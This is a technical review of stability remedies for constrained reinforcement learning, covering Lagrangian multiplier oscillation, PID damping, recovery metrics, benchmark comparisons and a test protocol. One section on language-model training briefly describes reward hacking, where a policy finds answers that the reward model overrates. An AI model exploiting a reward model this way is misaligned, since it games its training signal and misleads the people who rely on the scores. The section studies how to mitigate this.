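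Even with a curriculum, a penalty can need a lot of manual adjustment. In this study, tuning the cost function and the starting conditions took about two days for the walking policies. Developing a policy that gets the robot back on its feet after a fall took about a week, partly because dangers such as hard impacts and fast-swinging legs are hard to express as costs. That policy succeeded on its first attempt on the real robot, and Hwangbo and colleagues then raised its success rate to 100% by relaxing the limits on joint speed.

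### Schedules in language-model training

Many methods for training language models with reinforcement learning penalise the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. They do this because the reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. If the language model drifts far from where it started, it can find answers that score well only because the reward model overrates them.

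*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of relaxing this penalty. The first divides the coefficient β by the current stage number, so it falls to a half, a third, then a quarter of its initial value. The second keeps β constant but periodically replaces the reference model with the current model.

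In theory, resetting the reference policy and lowering the penalty coefficient should produce the same policy. For a reward R, a reference policy π₀ and a penalty coefficient β, the best policy is proportional to π₀·exp(R/β). If that policy becomes the new reference and training converges again with the same β, the result is proportional to π₀·exp(2R/β), which is also the best policy for the original reference with a coefficient of β/2. Any difference in practice must therefore come from the path training takes or from stages that stop before they converge.

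Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training a billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model to measure true quality. The falling coefficient did notably better than a constant one, but not as well as the resets. They attribute the gap to the resets keeping the policy close to the region where the reward model was reliable in the previous stage. A falling coefficient weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy but doesn't update the reference policy itself.

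The first half of this result isolates the effect of the schedule, because only β changed while the reference stayed the same. However, it covers only one task and one model. The advantage of resets over a constant penalty also depended on the model. Resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1% for this model, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family, the share was 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

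In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) tested a schedule relevant to training stability. The user specifies a confidence target p, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least p. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −p/(1 − p), which is −1 at p = 0.5 and −9 at p = 0.9. The large penalties at high targets can dominate the updates and make training erratic.

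One remedy multiplies all rewards by (1 − p)^b, where b is a stability coefficient. At p = 0.9, raising b from 0 to 1 shrinks the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.1 and the penalty for a wrong one from 9 to 0.9. Because both shrink by the same factor, the best policy stays the same, unlike when κ changes, and the model should still answer in the same cases. The schedule raises b linearly from 0 to 1 over training, so the training signal is strong while the model learns to tell targets apart and weaker afterwards.

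He and colleagues compared the schedule with constant values of b on a 4-billion-parameter model. With b = 0, the model learned to abstain more at higher targets, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b = 1, the rate barely differed between targets, and with b = 0.5 it differed only after about 400 steps. With the linear schedule, the rate at the highest target separated from the rates at the lower targets around the middle of training and stayed separate.

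The final results are less clear. Overconfidence here is the average amount by which accuracy falls short of the target, and all averages give eight benchmarks equal weight:

| Setting | Accuracy when the model must answer | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| b rises linearly | 46.6% | 0.114 |
| b rises along a sine curve | 46.2% | 0.111 |
| b = 0 | 45.7% | 0.096 |
| b = 0.5 | 45.8% | 0.094 |
| Falling learning rate | 45.3% | 0.100 |

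The linear schedule has the highest accuracy and the worst overconfidence. Much of its accuracy lead comes from AIME, a mathematics competition, where it scored 3.5 to 4.2 points higher than the constant settings, or about one problem on the 30-problem test. He and colleagues trained each setting only once, so the ranking could easily change with another run.

The comparison is still well designed, because it changes only the schedule and the version with a falling learning rate checks whether smaller updates late in training would have been enough. The training curves are reasonable evidence that a strong signal followed by a weaker one can reduce fluctuation, at least in the one run they show.

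Neither language-model experiment has a cost limit or a multiplier that responds to violations, so they don't test whether PPO-Lagrangian's oscillations also occur in language models. The closest counterpart to PPO-Lagrangian is Safe RLHF, which trains a language model on separate scores for helpfulness and harm and learns a multiplier on harm. That multiplier also builds up from past violations, so it could oscillate in the same way, a quarter cycle behind the measured harm.

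## Checking that the cost is steadier and the return has not fallen

A remedy for oscillation works if the cost swings less within each run and the policy earns as much return as before at the same average cost. Most published tables list only one average cost and one average return per method, which is too little information to check either condition. A cost that swings between 10 and 40 can have the same average as one that stays at 25.

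Trimmed averages hide even more. Belouadah and colleagues, who ran one of the two widest comparisons of these remedies, report the interquartile mean over the last 100 epochs. This mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the values, so a bad run or the peak of a swing may hardly affect it. But they also define three measures of what happens when a run breaks the limit.

### Measuring violations and recovery

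*Violation frequency* is the share of epochs in which the average cost exceeds the limit, counted after the first 30% of training. *Time to safety* is the recovery time compared earlier for CSPO, counted from the first epoch over the limit to the first epoch back within it. *Reward preservation* is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it. Here is a made-up run with a limit of 25:

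| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 22 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 24 | 21 | 26 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Return | 20 | 22 | 23 | 21 | 19 | 18 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The average cost is exactly 25, so this run would look safe in a table of averages. But the cost is over the limit in four of the ten epochs, a violation frequency of 40%. It goes over the limit in epoch 2 and is back within it in epoch 5, then goes over again in epoch 7 and is back within it in epoch 8, so the mean time to safety is 2 epochs.

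Reward preservation depends on which epoch counts as "before". Using the last safe epoch gives ratios of 19/20 and 20/18, which average 1.03. Using the first epoch over the limit gives 19/22 and 20/21, which average 0.91. The ratio is also unreliable when returns are close to zero or negative. For example, a fall from −1 to −2 gives a reward preservation of 2, which looks like a large gain.

Violation frequency depends heavily on the margin. An epoch of 20,000 steps holds 20 episodes, so with the standard deviation of 30 assumed earlier for single episodes, the measured cost has a standard error of 6.7. A perfectly steady policy would then give these results:

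| True cost | Violation frequency | Mean time to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 2.0 epochs |
| 20 | 23% | 1.3 epochs |
| 15 | 7% | 1.1 epochs |

Lowering the average cost from 25 to 20 more than halves the violation frequency without damping the oscillation. Time to safety is a better sign of slow swings. A noise-free cost that swings between 10 and 40 with a period of 63 epochs is also over the limit half the time, but each violation lasts about 32 epochs instead of 2. A swing of 1 either way would give the same 32 epochs, so time to safety doesn't measure the size of the swings. A moving average in the log merges short violations into longer ones, so only logs with the same smoothing are comparable.

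The size of the swings is measured separately, by the standard deviation of the cost within each run. Measurement error inflates this figure, but the variances of the swing and the error add, so the error variance can be subtracted from the logged variance. A swing of 15 either way has a standard deviation of 10.6, and measurement error with a standard deviation of 6.7 raises the logged figure to 12.5. If a remedy lowers the logged figure to 8, the standard deviation of the swing has fallen to 4.4. That is a reduction of almost 60%, although the logged figure fell by only 36%.

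OmniSafe's *Case Study* measures how steady the cost is by the largest violation during training and the share of costs below the limit. By these measures, a PID multiplier markedly reduced PPO-Lagrangian's extremes on four tasks. But the study pools episodes from five seeds without keeping their order, so a slow swing in cost looks the same as steady training with variable episodes. It also drops points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which are the extremes that the largest violation should capture.

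Returns are comparable only at equal cost. Suppose one method has a return of 23 on PointGoal1 at a cost of 25, and another has a return of 21 at a cost of 20. If allowing one more unit of cost raises the return by about 1, the second method would have a return of about 26 at a cost of 25, which makes it the better method.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports the share of episodes over the limit alongside the return. On PointGoal, its method, CCPO, got a higher return than FRI, an off-policy competitor, at a similar violation rate, so it did better on that task. On RacecarGoal, CCPO had fewer violations but a lower return. Ranking the two methods there requires deciding how much return to give up for the extra safety.

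### How much return a margin costs

Spoor and colleagues measured this exchange rate by sweeping 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale. Plotting final return against final cost gives the frontier R(C) for each of the eight tasks. Including the runs for learned multipliers, the study took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

The frontiers have different shapes. On PointCircle1, where the robot earns reward for driving in circles, the return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and hardly at all after that. On PointButton1 the frontier is almost straight. On Hopper it is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that.

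As with IP3O, keeping a margin below the limit lowers the return by roughly the margin's width times the local slope of return against cost. On Walker2d, a fixed multiplier gave a return of 2,669 at a cost of 3, while a learned one gave 3,128 at a cost of 23 and 3,400 at a cost of 382. The slope is therefore about 23 units of return per unit of cost between the first two points and 0.8 between the last two. Staying 5 below the limit would lower the return by about 4% at a limit of 25, but by only 0.1% at a limit of 400.

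The same penalty can appear to leave return unchanged at one limit and reduce it sharply at another. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task on both steep and flat stretches of its return-cost frontier, for example at limits of 15 and 40 on PointGoal1 and at 5 and 400 on Ant. They do not list the usual limit of 25 for any of the eight tasks.

Moskovitz and colleagues noticed that extreme limits can also hide oscillation. In OmniSafe's benchmark, a limit of 25 is less than 3% of unconstrained PPO's cost on Ant but 45% of its cost on PointGoal1. On Ant, a limit of 5 is useful for measuring how much a margin reduces return, but a limit of 400 is much better for detecting oscillation.

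A frontier also depends on the algorithm that produced it. In preliminary runs on PointCircle1, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with soft actor-critic and got a frontier with a different shape and a worse trade-off. A remedy for an off-policy method therefore needs to be compared with a frontier produced by that method.

### Fixed, gradient-updated and PID multipliers

Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting λ: a fixed value chosen from the sweep, the ordinary gradient update and a PID update. They used two limits per task and ten seeds. The table counts the tasks on which each method had the highest return among those whose average cost was within the limit:

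| Tasks and limit | Fixed | Gradient | PID | None within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 10 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Navigation, 25 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Velocity, 25 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Velocity, 400 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No method won consistently. On the navigation tasks, changing the limit from 10 to 25 reversed the ranking of the two learned multipliers. The counts are also fragile because they exclude any method whose average cost is even slightly over the limit. On PointPush1 with a limit of 25, the gradient-updated multiplier was excluded for an average cost of 25.35. That excess of 0.35 is much smaller than the standard deviation of 2.4 between runs.

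This is weak evidence about proportional damping, because K_P and K_I were both 0.0001. In the one-variable model, the proportional term adds √a·K_P/(2√K_I) to the damping ratio, which is only 0.005 for these gains with a = 1. Stooke and colleagues used K_P values of 0.25 and 1 in their main experiment. With K_I = 0.001, a K_P of 0.25 adds about 4, roughly 800 times as much. The gains aren't strictly comparable across studies, because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient in all their runs, but rescaling is unlikely to make up for such a large difference.

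There may also have been little oscillation to damp, since the model doesn't oscillate at a K_I of 0.0001 even without a proportional term. But a K_I that small raises the multiplier slowly. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the fixed multiplier was 4.67, while the PID multiplier started at 1. To rise from 1 to 4.67 at this K_I, the PID multiplier needed violations totaling 36,700, an average of 21 per epoch over the run's 1,750 epochs. PID finished with a return of 22.3 but a cost of 27.5, nearly three times the limit.

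The gradient update had a learning rate of 0.035. Even if Adam held each step to about that size, as in SafePO, λ could rise from 1 to 4.67 in about 105 epochs. The comparison therefore tests the multiplier's speed more than its damping. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one PID setting, which they describe as the most common in practice. If so, many published PID baselines may be barely damped.

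The results are more informative about differences between runs. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the standard deviation of the final cost across seeds was 428 with a fixed multiplier, 191 with the gradient update and 62 with PID. At that limit, the final cost varied most with the fixed multiplier on all four velocity tasks. A multiplier that responds to the measured cost, even slowly, brings separate runs to similar costs.

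Even when the average cost is under the limit, individual runs can exceed it. On PointButton1 with a limit of 25, PID had an average cost of 24.85 with a standard deviation of 8.4, so about half of the runs probably finished over the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit, and the frontier gives a rough estimate of how much return that would sacrifice. To bring nine runs in ten under 25, the average cost would have to fall to about 14. At a slope of 0.27, the return would drop by 2.9 units out of 5.4.

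### Twelve algorithms on nine tasks

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They used five seeds, 10 million steps and a limit of 25. These are the returns of the methods with a multiplier, with costs in brackets:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 2,961 (24.5) | 3,232 (24.5) |
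| Humanoid | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) | 6,093 (25.3) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 1,771 (23.1) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,230 (23.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Swimmer | 64 (30.5) | 67 (24.7) | 75 (2.6) | 91 (4.8) |
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.1 (24.3) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| PointButton | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 9.0 (25.2) | 10.2 (24.4) |
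| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 26.0 (25.0) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| CarButton | 0.5 (25.8) | −1.4 (32.7) | – | 0.7 (23.4) |

The next table covers two of the penalty methods, IPO and EPO. For a third, P3O, Belouadah and colleagues measured a return of 1,255 on Hopper at a cost of 24.4. P3O's return was similar in OmniSafe's separate benchmark, at 1,232, but it did poorly on the navigation tasks there.

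| Task | IPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,124 (26.6) | 2,755 (13.9) |
| Humanoid | 6,270 (30.4) | 5,746 (13.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,826 (23.8) | 2,102 (10.9) |
| Hopper | 186 (27.1) | 1,340 (12.1) |
| Swimmer | 45 (25.6) | 42 (19.2) |
| PointGoal | 23.4 (27.5) | 20.2 (24.6) |
| PointButton | 7.9 (28.6) | 6.4 (24.3) |
| CarGoal | 27.4 (27.1) | 25.1 (25.2) |
| CarButton | 1.1 (34.7) | 0.1 (24.2) |

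IPO's average cost is above the limit on eight of the nine tasks, and on six of those the whole 95% interval is above it. A barrier should keep the cost below the limit. IPO ran with a penalty factor of 10, so OmniSafe's formula gives cost a weight of 1 when it is 10 below the limit and 2 when it is 5 below. If λ* were 1, the cost would settle near 15. One possible explanation for the higher cost is again the code's cap on the penalty weight.

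EPO stays well under the limit on the velocity tasks, with costs between 11 and 19, but this lowers its return. On Ant, its return was 12% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, and its cost was about 10 units lower. This doesn't show that EPO learns less well, because the two methods ended at different points on the frontier between return and cost, which is probably steep there.

PID's return on the navigation tasks was at most 6.4, while PPO-Lagrangian's reached 27.7. OmniSafe's benchmark shows the same weakness when PID runs on PPO, but with TRPO its return was 19.2 on PointGoal1 and 25.5 on CarGoal1. The control rule is therefore probably not the problem, but a large K_P could be, because it raises the penalty sharply when early policies violate the limit. With K_P = 0.1, as in the ADRC experiments of Zhang and colleagues, an initial cost of 60 immediately sets λ to at least 3.5. Cost then has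 78% of the weight before the robot has learned to reach a goal. Belouadah and colleagues don't list the PID gains among their baseline settings, so readers can't check this explanation from the paper.

On HalfCheetah, PID, EPO, FOCOPS and C-TRPO all had higher returns than CSPO while staying within the cost limit. C-TRPO is the clearest case because its cost, 15.3, was almost the same as CSPO's, and its return, 2,749, was 37% higher.

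On the other eight tasks, CSPO has the highest return among the methods within the limit, but its lead is usually small. On each of these tasks, its 95% interval overlaps that of at least one method with a cost under 26. Intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so the overlap doesn't rule out a lead, but five seeds are too few to establish one.

Comparing returns at equal cost changes some of the gaps between methods. On PointGoal, CSPO's return was 2.0 higher than PPO-Lagrangian's, but its cost was also 1.7 higher. If return rises by about 1 per unit of cost, the extra cost accounts for most of the difference. APPO's cost was 0.6 higher than CSPO's, so CSPO's lead over APPO grows from 0.7 to about 1.3. Humanoid needs no adjustment, because CSPO had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian, PID, APPO and IPO at a much lower cost.

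Differences between studies are larger than most of these gaps. With a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian's return on PointGoal was 21.8 here, 22.8 in Spoor and colleagues' study, 13.0 in OmniSafe's benchmark and 9.4 in Milosevic and colleagues' study. A new method with a return of 15 would look better than the last two baselines but worse than the first two.

### What the recovery measures add

Belouadah and colleagues report recovery measures for six methods, all of which use multipliers. Ant is the cleanest test among their nine tasks because the average costs are nearly equal:

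| On Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 24.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Epochs over the limit | 122 | 135 | 139 | 123 |
| Time to safety, in epochs | 14.0 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Return | 3,134 | 3,190 | 2,961 | 3,232 |

CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian were each over the limit in about 35% of the 350 epochs after the first 30% of training, but PPO-Lagrangian's violations lasted almost three times as long. Dividing the epochs over the limit by the time to safety gives roughly 9 long violations per run for PPO-Lagrangian and 24 short ones for CSPO. A wider margin can't explain this, and CSPO's return didn't fall, so this is good evidence of damping. PID also shortened the violations without lowering the return. APPO shortened them most, but its return was 6% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's.

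On other tasks, the margin makes the comparison harder to interpret. On Hopper, CSPO was over the limit in only 13 epochs, compared with 83 for PPO-Lagrangian, but its average cost was 7.1. On PointButton, CSPO was over the limit in 104 epochs, more than PPO-Lagrangian's 83. CSPO had the fewest epochs over the limit of the six methods on five of the nine tasks.

Reward preservation differs little between the six methods. On Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, it is between 0.99 and 1.06 for all of them. PPO-Lagrangian has a lower value, 0.82, on Hopper, where the return also varied greatly between runs.

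CSPO also had an advantage because it was the developers' own method and they tuned its α to each kind of task, while each penalty method ran with one coefficient. The developers' tests of λ's starting value and learning rate partly address this concern. On the tasks they tried, CSPO reached similar results with starting values from 0.001 to 0.05, while PPO-Lagrangian depended more on both settings. They also varied the cost limit on PointGoal, but only for CSPO. The conference poster by Belouadah and colleagues shows six of the nine tasks and omits HalfCheetah, Swimmer and CarGoal.

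The comparison leaves out IP3O and the Proactive CPO of Yang and colleagues, and it has no recovery measures for IPO, EPO or P3O. It can therefore show that some multipliers recover faster than others, but not whether a smooth penalty inside the limit trains more steadily than a well-damped multiplier.

### A test protocol

The following procedure works for any of the remedies:

1. Start with a baseline that oscillates in single runs, at the task and limit of interest. If its cost is already steady, there is nothing for the remedy to improve.
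2. Change one thing. To test proportional damping, set K_P and leave K_I alone. To test CSPO's steepness scaling, compare CSPO with a version in which w is constant. To test IP3O's smooth penalty, swap the penalty function inside P3O.
3. Give both versions the same number of trial settings, and choose the settings on seeds or tasks that the final comparison doesn't use. Report every gain and coefficient, including the baseline's.
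4. Repeat the test at several limits. They should include a steep and a flat stretch of the frontier, and at least one limit near the middle of the cost range.
5. Match the average costs. If the remedy ends at a cost of 20 with a limit of 25, train the baseline with a stricter limit until it also averages 20. Then compare the swings and the returns.
6. Train for at least five full swings after the first overshoot, and until the return has levelled off. With swings of 63 iterations, that means more than 315 iterations after the overshoot.
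7. Plot the cost and λ for each seed separately. Next to the average cost and return, report the time to safety and the standard deviation within each run, with the measurement error subtracted.

The number of seeds limits how small a fall in return a comparison can detect. In the runs by Spoor and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian's return on PointGoal1 had a standard deviation of 1.85 between seeds. With five runs per version, a standard test would reliably detect only a difference of about 3.3, or 14% of the return. With twenty runs per version, it would detect a difference of about 7%. A comparison with five seeds can therefore miss a 10% fall in return, which may be more than the user will accept for a steadier cost.

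It helps to write down beforehand which results would count against the remedy. For example, the remedy has failed if it makes the swings within runs less than 30% smaller than the baseline's at the same average cost, or if it lowers the return by more than 5%. If violations become less frequent but the advantage disappears once the costs match, the remedy has only added a margin, and a stricter limit would have done the same. If the baseline does just as well after equal tuning, the improvement came from the tuning.
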